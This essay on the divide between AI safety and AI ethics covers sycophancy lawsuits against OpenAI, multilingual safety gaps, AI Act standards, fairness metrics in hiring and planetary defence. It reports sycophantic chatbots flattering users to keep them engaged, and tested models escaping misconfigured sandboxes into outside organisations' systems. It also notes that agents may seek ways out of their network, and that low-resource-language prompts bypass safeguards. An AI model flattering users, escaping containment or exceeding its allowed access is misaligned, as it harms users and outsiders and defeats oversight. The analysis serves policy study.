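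Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the attorneys general accuse the company of using sycophancy to keep people engaged, collecting children's data without proper consent, and releasing products whose agents may commit computer crimes. The complaint about data would fall under AI ethics and the one about agents under AI safety, but the attorneys general had no reason to separate them, because their main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they weren't.

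### Separate fields or commercial pressure?

The separation between fields was probably not the main cause, because people at OpenAI knew about the danger when the company approved the April update. Its staff had discussed sycophancy, some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, and its testers had noticed that something was wrong. The WHO was in a similar position after the letter of July 2020, when it had the relevant knowledge but hadn't yet changed its decision.

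Commercial pressure explains that decision better. Users liked the update, and OpenAI gave their approval more weight than its testers' doubts. Other companies face the same temptation. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers higher and were more willing to use the model again. A company that trains its chatbot to get good ratings will therefore tend to make it sycophantic, even if its researchers know each other's work well.

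The Raine family's lawyers allege that Sam Altman brought forward GPT-4o's original launch to beat Google and overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reports that they promise to prove OpenAI rushed the product out to make billions. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit and shouldn't count for much until a court has examined the evidence.

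Profit doesn't explain everything, though, because running a test for sycophancy would have been in OpenAI's interest. Such a test costs little compared with training a model, and the April update embarrassed the company so badly that it withdrew the new version within days. The separation between fields matters more here. Safety researchers had published tests of whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, but these don't measure whether it encourages a lonely person to avoid their friends. Testing for that requires clinicians and people who study emotional reliance to help decide what a good answer would be.

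So the separation probably explains why no standard test existed, and commercial pressure explains why OpenAI launched the update without one, despite its testers' doubts. Commercial pressure seems to have mattered more in the April episode, because the company already had most of the knowledge it needed. It is less clear which cause mattered more in Adam Raine's case, where the evidence is sealed and the central question is what OpenAI knew in 2024.

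### Languages other than English

AI ethicists have long studied how unequally language technology serves people. Pratik Joshi and colleagues, in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (2020), estimated that about 88% of the languages they classified had almost none of the data needed to build such technology. Some supported languages can also cost more to use than others, because companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same passage could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

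AI safety researchers study whether a model's safeguards work. A safeguard that works in English but not in Bengali concerns both AI safety and AI ethics. Its failure in Bengali may help someone who wants to misuse the model, and it leaves ordinary Bengali speakers with less protection than English speakers.

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Yue Deng and colleagues put the same harmful questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in ten languages. Even when nobody was trying to get around the safeguards, questions in languages with little training data were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as questions in languages with plenty of it. Those models are now old, and the figure may not hold for current ones.

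For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 safety papers, published from 2020 to 2024 at the main conferences on language processing, to see whether researchers were closing the gap. English dominated, and its lead was growing. Even widely spoken languages with plenty of data received little attention, and researchers rarely studied a language other than English on its own. Researchers who studied English often didn't say so in their papers, so a reader could easily mistake a result about English for one about language models in general.

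The survey leaves out the large machine-learning conferences and companies' internal tests, so it can't show how much work companies do in other languages. It also counts papers rather than measuring harm, and a few good papers might be enough if the same fix worked in every language.

National AI safety institutes have since jointly tested models in some of these languages. Singapore led the exercise, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested two models that anyone can download, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards.

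The safeguards worked better in some languages, and against some types of harm, than others. The institutes also compared AI judges' verdicts with those of human reviewers and found that the AI judges' reliability varied. This matters for AI safety because about 94% of safety papers use automated measurements, according to Silva and Oduro. If the automated judge is also less reliable in Telugu, it may miss the failures the researchers are looking for.

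Companies also have little commercial reason to hire translators and reviewers for a language with few paying customers. Governments such as Singapore's and Kenya's have a different incentive, because they have citizens who use chatbots in Malay and Kiswahili, regardless of how much revenue those users bring OpenAI.

Researchers appear to have done little work on the overlap between these two cases. The clinicians in OpenAI's network have practised in 60 countries, but the results OpenAI published in October 2025 aren't broken down by language. Nobody outside the company can tell from them whether a person describing a crisis in Kiswahili gets the same help as one describing it in English.

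### What the British and American institutes leave out

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious risks to security, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work wouldn't change.

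The institute's remit had narrowed on paper, since its founding plan of 2023 had included AI's effects on society, but it still studies some of those effects. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it said that a third of the British people it surveyed had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. It also took part in the multilingual tests, which could count as work on either bias or security.

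Several British regulators cover what the institute leaves out. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law, the Information Commissioner's Office deals with unfair use of personal data, and Ofcom regulates online platforms, including some of their duties to protect free expression. The equality commission supported Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black Uber Eats courier who lost access to his work after problems with the company's facial-recognition checks. He received a settlement in 2024.

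So regulators in Britain are responsible for bias, but they have different tools from the institute. The institute employs specialists who test leading models before release. The regulators mostly act on systems already in use, often after someone complains, and none of them routinely tests new models for bias before release.

The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Its new tasks included making voluntary agreements with AI companies, testing for risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, assessing foreign AI systems, and resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

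Unlike the British announcement, this one didn't explicitly exclude work on discrimination, but none of the listed tasks covers it. *Wired* had reported in March 2025 that new instructions to the institute's outside partners replaced "AI fairness" with a request to reduce "ideological bias". The new instructions were about a model's political slant, which is a legitimate subject, but AI ethicists who study bias usually want to know whether a system treats some groups worse than others.

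Other American bodies, such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which covers hiring, still have powers over discrimination, and people can sue employers themselves. But in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice harms one group more than another without proof of intent. Such cases matter especially for AI, because the programmers of biased software seldom meant to discriminate. That leaves more of the enforcement to private plaintiffs and the states. California's employment discrimination rules, for instance, have explicitly covered automated hiring tools since October 2025.

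### The scope of the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments requested at the 2023 summit in Britain, summarises research on the risks of general-purpose AI. Roytburg and Miller claim that such landmark reports concentrate on existential risk and controlling AI systems, and largely neglect bias and fairness. They cite the first full edition (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025).

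The 2025 text doesn't support them. Bias and loss of control each get one of its thirteen sections on particular risks, both in the chapter on malfunctions, which also has a section on reliability. Other sections deal with privacy, copyright and the environment, all familiar subjects in AI ethics. Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* highlighted the warning that AI systems can amplify racial, cultural and gender bias. Even the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) named biased outputs among the harms already happening.

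The 2025 edition also had contributors from outside safety research, including Deborah Raji, who had complained in 2023 that talk of existential risk was a distraction. One could still argue that the section on bias was too short or too technical, but that is different from saying the report neglected bias.

The claim fits the next edition much better. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities. It has eight sections on particular risks, down from thirteen, and bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact no longer have their own. It keeps the sections on loss of control, reliability and jobs, and adds one on human autonomy. The new section deals partly with companion chatbots and emotional reliance, a problem that had fallen between the fields.

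Bengio and colleagues openly acknowledge the change, which they decided on after consulting widely. They argue that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest. A footnote lists the subjects that the earlier edition covered, and they refer readers to the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for the wider concerns.

That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but the panel wasn't yet ready to do its share. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members only in February 2026, the month the report came out. More established bodies cover some of what the report dropped. The International Energy Agency studies the electricity that data centres use, data protection authorities deal with privacy, and courts are deciding copyright cases. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI covers bias across countries, but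 Roytburg and Miller criticise it for leaving out long-term catastrophic risks.

The UN panel can bring together the evidence on all these subjects, but it has no power to test a company's model before release or punish a company that discriminates.

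## What gets lost between researchers, regulators and engineers?

A law can forbid discrimination without specifying how to measure it, but an engineer building a hiring system needs a measure. Lawyers and engineers can each reasonably think the other should choose it. The European Union ran into this problem when it asked technical committees to fill in the details of its AI Act. AI companies had a different problem in 2026, when models being tested got into other organisations' systems. Much of the knowledge missing in those tests was ordinary security engineering, which the companies very probably had.

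### How the AI Act relies on technical standards

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It states these duties in legal terms. For example, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its developer must check the training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a maximum acceptable difference between groups.

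European product law has worked this way for decades. Legislators set the aims for products such as toys and lifts, and technical committees write harmonised standards that explain how to meet them. Companies don't have to follow a standard, but if they do, the authorities presume that their product meets the law. Most companies want that protection, so the people who write the standards largely decide what the law requires in practice.

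In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, which bring together the national standards bodies of 34 countries, to write the standards for the AI Act. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, took on the work. Its meeting in Norway in May 2025 drew more than 300 experts from 24 countries, alongside over 1,000 specialists from national committees, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. When the committee finishes a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act. Companies that follow the standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers only if it passes this check and the EU's Official Journal lists it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

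| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | The Commission asks for the standards |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | First deadline for the standards passes |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure and aim for the end of 2026 |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes changes to the Act |
| 27 July 2026 | The changes enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of most high-risk duties |
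| 2 December 2027 | New start for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

Euronews (2025) reported in April that the standards would be late. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, blames their complexity, the standards bodies' limited resources and the time such a large and varied committee needs to agree. Some of the Act's requirements were also new, so JTC 21 had no international standard to adapt for these. Smith adds that the experts argued about working methods and who could take part.

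In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) tried to speed up their standards work by cutting the number of stages before publication and asking for a small group of experts, all already active on the committee, to finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

The Commission also missed its deadline for guidance on high-risk AI systems. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* quotes Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which argued that policymakers should give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves". Policymakers eventually did, through an amendment that White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* traces to a package the Commission proposed in November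 2025. The amendment took effect six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. CMS attributes the change to late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

The delay mainly postponed protections for people whom AI ethicists study, such as job applicants and borrowers, though existing discrimination and data protection law still covers them. The EU kept to its timetable on many of the risks that concern AI safety researchers. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, including the duties to deal with systemic risks from the largest ones. Those rules didn't have to wait for JTC 21 because the Commission had already endorsed a separate code of practice for them.

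### Who should decide what is fair?

Some critics doubt that a standards committee should make these decisions at all. When the AI Act was still a draft, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making. In January 2025, an organisation asked the Commission how transparent CEN and CENELEC had to be and how varied the backgrounds of JTC 21's experts were. It later complained to the European Ombudsman.

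The criticism is reasonable, because an expert who can tell whether a lift cable will hold has no special authority on how much inequality between job applicants a society should accept. The faster procedure probably makes this problem worse, since a small group of people who are already active leaves less room for anyone who joined late or couldn't afford to attend years of meetings.

On the other hand, a parliament can't write technical rules for every use of AI, and the Commission can reject a standard based on a misreading of the Act. A standard can also specify what developers should test, record and explain without specifying the result they should reach. But if it specifies only the procedure, the company selling the system chooses the measure of fairness and has an interest in choosing one its system passes.

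### One hiring system and several answers

Choosing between accuracy and equal acceptance rates would be hard even for a committee of human rights lawyers. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 60 from group A are qualified but only 30 from group B. A perfectly accurate system accepts only those 90 people, so group B's acceptance rate is 30%, half of group A's 60%.

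American agencies have long used a rule of thumb for such ratios. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they generally treat it as evidence of "adverse impact" if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The perfectly accurate system fails by a wide margin. An engineer could make it pass in at least three ways:

| System | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted |
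|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly accurate | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept more from B | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0 | 18 from B |
| Accept fewer from A | 37 | 30 | 0.81 | 23 from A | 0 |
| Keep the total at 90 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 10 from A | 10 from B |

If the employer keeps all 60 qualified people from group A, the system has to accept 18 of group B's 70 unqualified applicants (26%) and none of group A's 40. Any other way to pass makes more than 18 mistakes.

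In each of the last three rows, the system treats people with the same qualifications differently depending on their group. To avoid this, it would have to accept qualified people at the same rate, t, in both groups, and unqualified people at the same rate, f. It would then select a share 0.6t + 0.4f of group A and 0.3t + 0.7f of group B. The second share is at least four-fifths of the first only if

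f ≥ 0.47t

The system would have to accept unqualified people at almost half the rate it accepts qualified ones, and no employer would pay for such a system.

When the groups differ this much, an employer can't have all three of an accurate system, similar selection rates and equal treatment of equally qualified people. Mathematics can't show which of the three to give up, and neither the AI Act nor Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the American law on discrimination at work, specifies a measure of fairness.

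Under American law, though, a low ratio has only ever been the start of an argument, which has three steps in court. First, the applicant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would have caused less disparity. An employer with a perfectly accurate system would have a good answer at the second step.

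An engineer who programs the four-fifths rule into the system as a limit turns a reason to investigate into a requirement. It is also a mistake to treat a pass as proof that the system is legal, because under the regulations, differences too small to fail the rule can still count as adverse impact. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told employers that a hiring tool could satisfy the rule and still be unlawful, as Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI* describes.

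### The four-fifths rule in late 2026

The American government is now abandoning the rule. In September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close complaints based only on disparate impact, according to The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination*. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines containing the rule are unconstitutional, because they hold employers liable for unequal results whatever their likely intent, and so push them to make decisions by race.

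That worry has some basis. In the hiring example, an employer who fears a lawsuit over a ratio of 0.5 might reject 23 qualified people from group A. Similarly, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done best. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself illegal discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

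But the doctrine began with a case about a poor test. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for jobs where neither had much to do with performance, and the requirement disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1971 without finding that it had meant to discriminate. A law that banned only intentional discrimination would probably not cover a hiring model that had learned to select for an equally irrelevant trait.

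The opinion states the executive branch's view and doesn't bind the courts. On 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw its guidelines on adverse impact, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The agency doesn't seem to have published the rule by early December, so the guidelines still apply to private employers, although the EEOC no longer pursues adverse impact cases. Applicants can still sue under Title VII, and 14 state attorneys general say disparate impact remains enforceable. Some companies that sell AI hiring tools also use the four-fifths rule in their bias audits, and their software could easily keep using it after the government has withdrawn it.

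### Why European courts use no fixed ratio

The EU has no equivalent rule of thumb. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) looked at how the European Court of Justice decides whether a rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The court mostly uses phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more", and rarely gives a figure.

The figures it does give measure something different from the American ratio. In some cases about part-time workers, the court asked what share of those affected were women, and found a presumption of discrimination at 87% and 87.9%, while in another case 80% was enough. An advocate general, who advises the court, thought 60% would probably be too low. In the hiring example, 70 of the 110 people the accurate system rejects, or 64%, are in group B. So a system that plainly fails the American rule might not even raise a presumption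 of discrimination in Europe.

It might in other circumstances, because the threshold varies. The court can accept a smaller disparity if it has lasted for years. The European Court of Human Rights has also accepted a smaller disparity for a minority, in a case about Roma children sent to special schools. Wachter and colleagues argue that this flexibility is deliberate and valuable, since how much inequality is unlawful should depend on what people lose, who they are and how their country has treated them. They conclude that nobody can automate this judgement.

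They also think flexibility is risky when software makes the decisions. A woman who reads a job advertisement saying "men only" knows she has a complaint, but an applicant whom an algorithm ranks 40th may never find out why. And if the law doesn't specify a measure, developers can pick the one that favours them most.

Wachter and colleagues therefore want everyone to report the same statistic, conditional demographic disparity, and let judges decide what it means. The statistic compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant way. Group B makes up 64% of those rejected but only 33% of those accepted. This disparity disappears among people with the same qualifications, because the system accepts everyone who is qualified and no one else. A court would still have to decide whether the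 employer's idea of "qualified" is legitimate.

It seems best for engineers to produce the evidence and judges to make the moral and legal decision. This depends on both sides stating their assumptions, but *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that both computer scientists and lawyers often leave theirs unstated.

### What engineers leave out when they simplify

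Programmers make hard problems manageable by ignoring details that don't matter to the task. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst and colleagues, argued that researchers on fair machine learning ignore important details, and described five traps, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarises.

The hiring example falls into at least two of these traps. It starts when the applications arrive, so it leaves out who heard about the job and whether a manager later overrules the system. Selbst and colleagues call this omission the framing trap. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) makes the same criticism of the idea of a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

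The example also illustrates the formalism trap, in which a formula stands in for an idea that people argue about. It treats "qualified" as a fact, but in practice the label may come from managers' ratings of earlier employees. If those managers underrated people from group B, some of the 18 "unqualified" people in the second row of the table could do the job well, and the system that looks less accurate may be the better one.

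The other three concern what happens outside the formula. A system designed to hire warehouse staff may work badly for nurses. Applicants may learn to write for the software, and managers may stop reading applications themselves. The employer may not need software at all, and could do more for group B by paying for training. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) reports that some scholars in the humanities want people to ask whether certain systems should exist, a question no one can answer by measuring fairness.

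AI safety researchers can make the same mistakes. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applied the traps to several branches of AI research and found that AI safety considered how a system changes the society around it, but only in a narrowly formal way. A safety researcher who reports that a model passed 98% of its tests has also left something out if the tests don't resemble how people use the model.

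These criticisms are mostly right, but they are hard for an engineer to act on. Every system simplifies, and an engineer who is advised to consider the context still doesn't know which applicants the system should accept. If the critics don't specify what the system should do, the programmer will decide without them.

### Safety tests that reached outside systems

Engineering cannot settle what is fair. The testing failures of 2026 were a simpler problem, because security engineers had known for decades how to prevent many of them.

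Researchers test whether a model could break into computer networks by having it attack imitation targets on an isolated network and recording how far it gets. The isolation matters as much as the tasks, because if someone leaves a route to the internet open, the model may reach real computers and may have no reliable way to tell them from the imitations.

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models being tested had entered outside organisations' systems. In several cases someone had misconfigured the test environment. Tests meant to protect people from AI attacks had therefore exposed outsiders to such attacks without their consent. Universities usually require an ethics committee's approval before an experiment that puts people at risk, but company tests of this kind have no established equivalent.

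The skill missing from the badly configured tests was largely security engineering. People who study computer viruses routinely run dangerous software on isolated machines, and they know how to check that nothing can get out. Designing a good test of a model's abilities takes different knowledge, of how models behave and how to score them, and someone can be excellent at it without any training in security engineering.

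The companies very probably employed people with both skills. Google's Project Zero team has looked for security flaws in widely used software since 2014, and Meta defends services with billions of users. Anthropic is much smaller, but it has publicly committed to protecting its models from theft, which takes the same kind of expertise. If those people had no say over the test networks, the important division was between teams in the same company, as it partly was with OpenAI's sycophantic update.

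A wrong setting doesn't prove that security engineers were absent, however, because they make mistakes too, especially when rushed. Having a second person check the network before each test, and someone watch the traffic during it, may do more good than adding staff. New security engineers won't help much if researchers can still start a test without asking them.

Some of the knowledge needed to contain an AI agent may still get lost between security engineering and AI safety. An ordinary virus mostly does what its author wrote, but an AI agent looks for new ways to finish its task, which may include leaving the network. Security engineers could underestimate this if they don't follow research on how models pursue goals. AI safety researchers expect such behaviour, but they may not know how many ways out an ordinary network has. A company that wants to contain a capable agent needs both groups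 to design the containment test together before the agent runs.

### Work that joins the groups

Researchers in technical AI governance try to give regulators the technical help they lack. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Anka Reuel and colleagues, defines the field as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. Such work can show where rules are needed and whether a proposed rule would achieve its aim. It can also provide ways to enforce a rule or reward compliance. For example, a limit on the computing power used to train a model is of little use unless an inspector can check how much a company used.

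The paper is mainly a catalogue of unsolved problems, written for technical researchers and funders. This is useful because researchers can't choose to work on a neglected problem unless they know it exists. But the paper doesn't show that regulators will use the answers, or that universities will hire the people who find them. National AI institutes, which employ technical specialists inside government, address part of this difficulty.

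Some joint work has already produced tools. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT worked with the company LatticeFlow on COMPL-AI, which translates requirements of the AI Act into tests for language models. They ran it on 12 models and found weaknesses in robustness and fairness, among other areas. COMPL-AI is their own reading of the Act, and passing its tests gives a company no legal protection. Amazon has built the statistic that Wachter and colleagues proposed into software for its cloud customers, so a developer can calculate it without reading European case law.

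The EU's changes of July 2026 also deal with a conflict between two of its laws. A developer usually needs to know people's ethnicity to check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, but data protection law restricts the use of that information. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the changes extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This makes it easier for developers to look for discrimination, though they still have to choose how to measure it.

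## What does planetary defence show about separate fields?

Planetary defence, the work of finding asteroids and comets that could hit the Earth and preparing to deflect them or limit the damage, does well without addressing most of the world's other problems. Nobody blames asteroid researchers for not working on climate change, so it can seem unfair to blame AI safety researchers for not working on bias. The comparison is only partly right, because asteroids and climate change have almost nothing to do with each other, while AI safety and AI ethics researchers study the same systems, which the same companies build under the same laws.

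In September 2022, as NASA prepared to crash a spacecraft into an asteroid, Common Dreams (2022) collected complaints from Twitter that climate change was the more serious threat. The planetary astronomer Michael Busch called it a problem thousands of times greater. Peter Kalmus, a climate scientist at NASA, was glad of the test but thought the real danger came from burning fossil fuels. Both were complaining about society's priorities, and neither asked the people who track asteroids to start modelling the climate. AI ethicists often make the same kind of complaint about AI safety. The comparison with asteroids doesn't answer it, because a field can be right to specialise and still get too much attention.

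### How planetary defence began

Planetary defence owes much to research that began in the late 1970s, when the geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long a thin layer of clay near Gubbio, in Italy, had taken to form. The layer dates from the time the dinosaurs died out. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but arrives steadily in dust from space, so more iridium would mean the layer had taken longer to form. With the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, they found about 30 times the normal amount, far too much for a steady fall of dust to explain. In 1980 the four proposed that an asteroid about 10 km wide had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block the sunlight plants need. Many geologists doubted this until 1991, when researchers linked the extinction to a huge buried crater in Mexico.

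Politicians took more notice after a comet hit Jupiter in 1994. Some of its fragments left scars larger than the Earth, according to Astronomy (2025). In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids over 1 km wide within ten years. Asteroids of that size could cause a global catastrophe, and astronomers then knew of about a fifth of them. In 2005 Congress extended the goal to asteroids over 140 m wide, which could devastate a region, and set a deadline of 2020.

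An undated count by NASA shows how far the search has got:

| Width | Found | Estimated still to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 874 | 50 | 95% |
| Over 140 m | 11,373 | 14,000 | 45% |

NASA has therefore passed the first goal and missed the second by a long way. In February 2026 its planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said about 40% of the smaller asteroids had been found, according to The Washington Times (2026). Estimates of this percentage differ slightly because nobody knows exactly how many asteroids remain undiscovered.

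In 2016 NASA brought this work together in its Planetary Defense Coordination Office. The agency is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will find the undiscovered asteroids by detecting their heat. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that a shortage of funds raised the expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028. NASA hopes to launch in autumn 2027, but the telescope will then need 10 to 12 years to finish the search. In October 2026 NASA (2026) was still working on the spacecraft.

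DART, the 2022 test that drew the complaints, went better than planned. NASA aimed at Dimorphos, a body 151 m wide that orbits a larger asteroid, because astronomers could measure the effect by timing its orbit. NASA's minimum for success was a change of 73 seconds. The collision shortened the orbit by about 33 minutes, according to the European Space Agency (ESA)'s *Newsletter December 2026* (2026). ESA's Hera probe reached the pair in November 2026, and its first images showed that a crater as wide as Dimorphos had flattened one face.

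*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's judgement that "no other existential risk is as well-handled as that of asteroids and comets". That may be true, but the other risks are handled poorly. Nancy Chabot, who led DART, said in February 2026 that no spacecraft was ready to deflect an asteroid if astronomers found one heading for Earth (Exame, *15 mil asteroides que podem destruir cidades não são monitorados, diz Nasa*, 2026).

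### The case of asteroid 2024 YR4

Planetary defence is made up of several specialisms, which had to work together on a real asteroid in early 2025. On 27 December 2024 the University of Hawaii's ATLAS survey reported the asteroid, now called 2024 YR4, using a telescope in Chile. Observatories around the world sent further measurements to the Minor Planet Center, which collects them. Three groups, at NASA, ESA and a service called the NEO Dynamics Site, then independently calculated the odds of an impact on 22 December 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which has signatories in 28 countries, waited until all three agreed that the chance had passed 1%. On 29 January it notified the United Nations that the chance was 1.3% (IAWN, 2025).

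The network didn't have to argue about whether 1.3% was enough. It and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), through which space agencies coordinate possible missions, had agreed years earlier on who should act and when. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) sets out these limits:

| Action | Chance of impact | Width | Time until impact |
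|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the public and the UN | Over 1% | Over 10 m | Any |
| Start planning a space mission | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |
| Start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |

The two groups chose 1% as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. Preparation on the ground starts later because emergency planners need to know roughly where the asteroid might land, and astronomers can estimate that better once the odds of impact are higher. The 20-metre limit is low because an object about 18 m wide did surprising damage in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013.

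2024 YR4 was the first asteroid to meet the criteria for a UN warning, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near-Earth asteroids*. The mission planners met a week later. They didn't yet know whether the asteroid qualified for a mission, because its estimated width was between 40 and 90 m. They decided to keep watching it and told the UN that it was "premature" to recommend specific missions (SMPAG, 2025).

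The chance of an impact rose to 3.1% on 18 February, and within five days astronomers had practically ruled one out. In late January they could place the asteroid's position in December 2032 only to within about 1.4 million km either way. By 18 February they had narrowed this to about 460,000 km. The Earth was still inside the range and took up a larger share of it, so the chance of an impact had risen. After a few more observations, the range no longer included the Earth, and the chance fell to almost nothing.

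The odds never reached the 10% at which emergency planners would have started work. In the United States, NASA would have passed the threat to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Federal Emergency Management Agency. A government working group had reviewed these arrangements in the National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021). The report made clear that NASA could warn other agencies without waiting for White House approval, which matters if an asteroid is hours away. It also suggested adding the Department of Energy to the list of agencies NASA must tell. That department looks after American nuclear warheads, so anyone planning to use one against an asteroid would need its help.

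Astronomers lost sight of the asteroid 2024 YR4 in spring 2025, when it still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. In February 2026 a team found it again with the James Webb Space Telescope, which astronomers had designed to study distant galaxies. According to *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, the asteroid should pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre.

This was a fairly easy test, because the danger disappeared before anyone had to pay for a mission or evacuate a city. Still, each group knew when its own work began. It also helped that three centres could calculate the same probability and compare answers. Nobody can calculate the chance of losing control of an AI system in that way, so AI ethicists who distrust safety researchers' estimates can't check them against a second calculation.

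### From asteroid dust to nuclear winter

Research on asteroids has also helped people who study a very different danger. The Alvarez group assumed that dust from the asteroid impact they proposed stayed in the air for several years. The atmospheric scientists Brian Toon, James Pollack, Thomas Ackerman and Richard Turco modelled the cloud and found that the particles would clump together and fall out within months, which was still long enough to leave the ground dark and cold.

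In 1983 the same four scientists and the astronomer Carl Sagan published a study of what dust and smoke from a nuclear war would do to the climate. They concluded that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause severe cold far from the fighting, an effect that became known as nuclear winter. They drew on their earlier work on asteroid dust, volcanoes and dust storms on Mars, and on a 1982 paper by Paul Crutzen and John Birks, which had pointed out how much smoke a nuclear war would produce. Later models gave milder cooling, and scientists still disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the air.

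A few people who understood dust in the atmosphere noticed that they could apply what they knew to nuclear war, even though nobody had told asteroid researchers that it was their responsibility. Two fields can gain from this kind of contact without either taking on the other's whole subject.

### Could a defence against asteroids become a weapon?

In 1994 Sagan and Steven Ostro, who studied asteroids by radar, also warned in *Nature* that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it. If one ignores the Earth's gravity, about 100 times as many asteroids pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre as hit it, because the area of a target grows with the square of its radius. A country able to move asteroids that far could therefore choose from about 100 times as many as would hit the Earth naturally. Sagan and Ostro wanted astronomers to keep searching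 for asteroids, but opposed building deflection systems before anyone had found a real threat.

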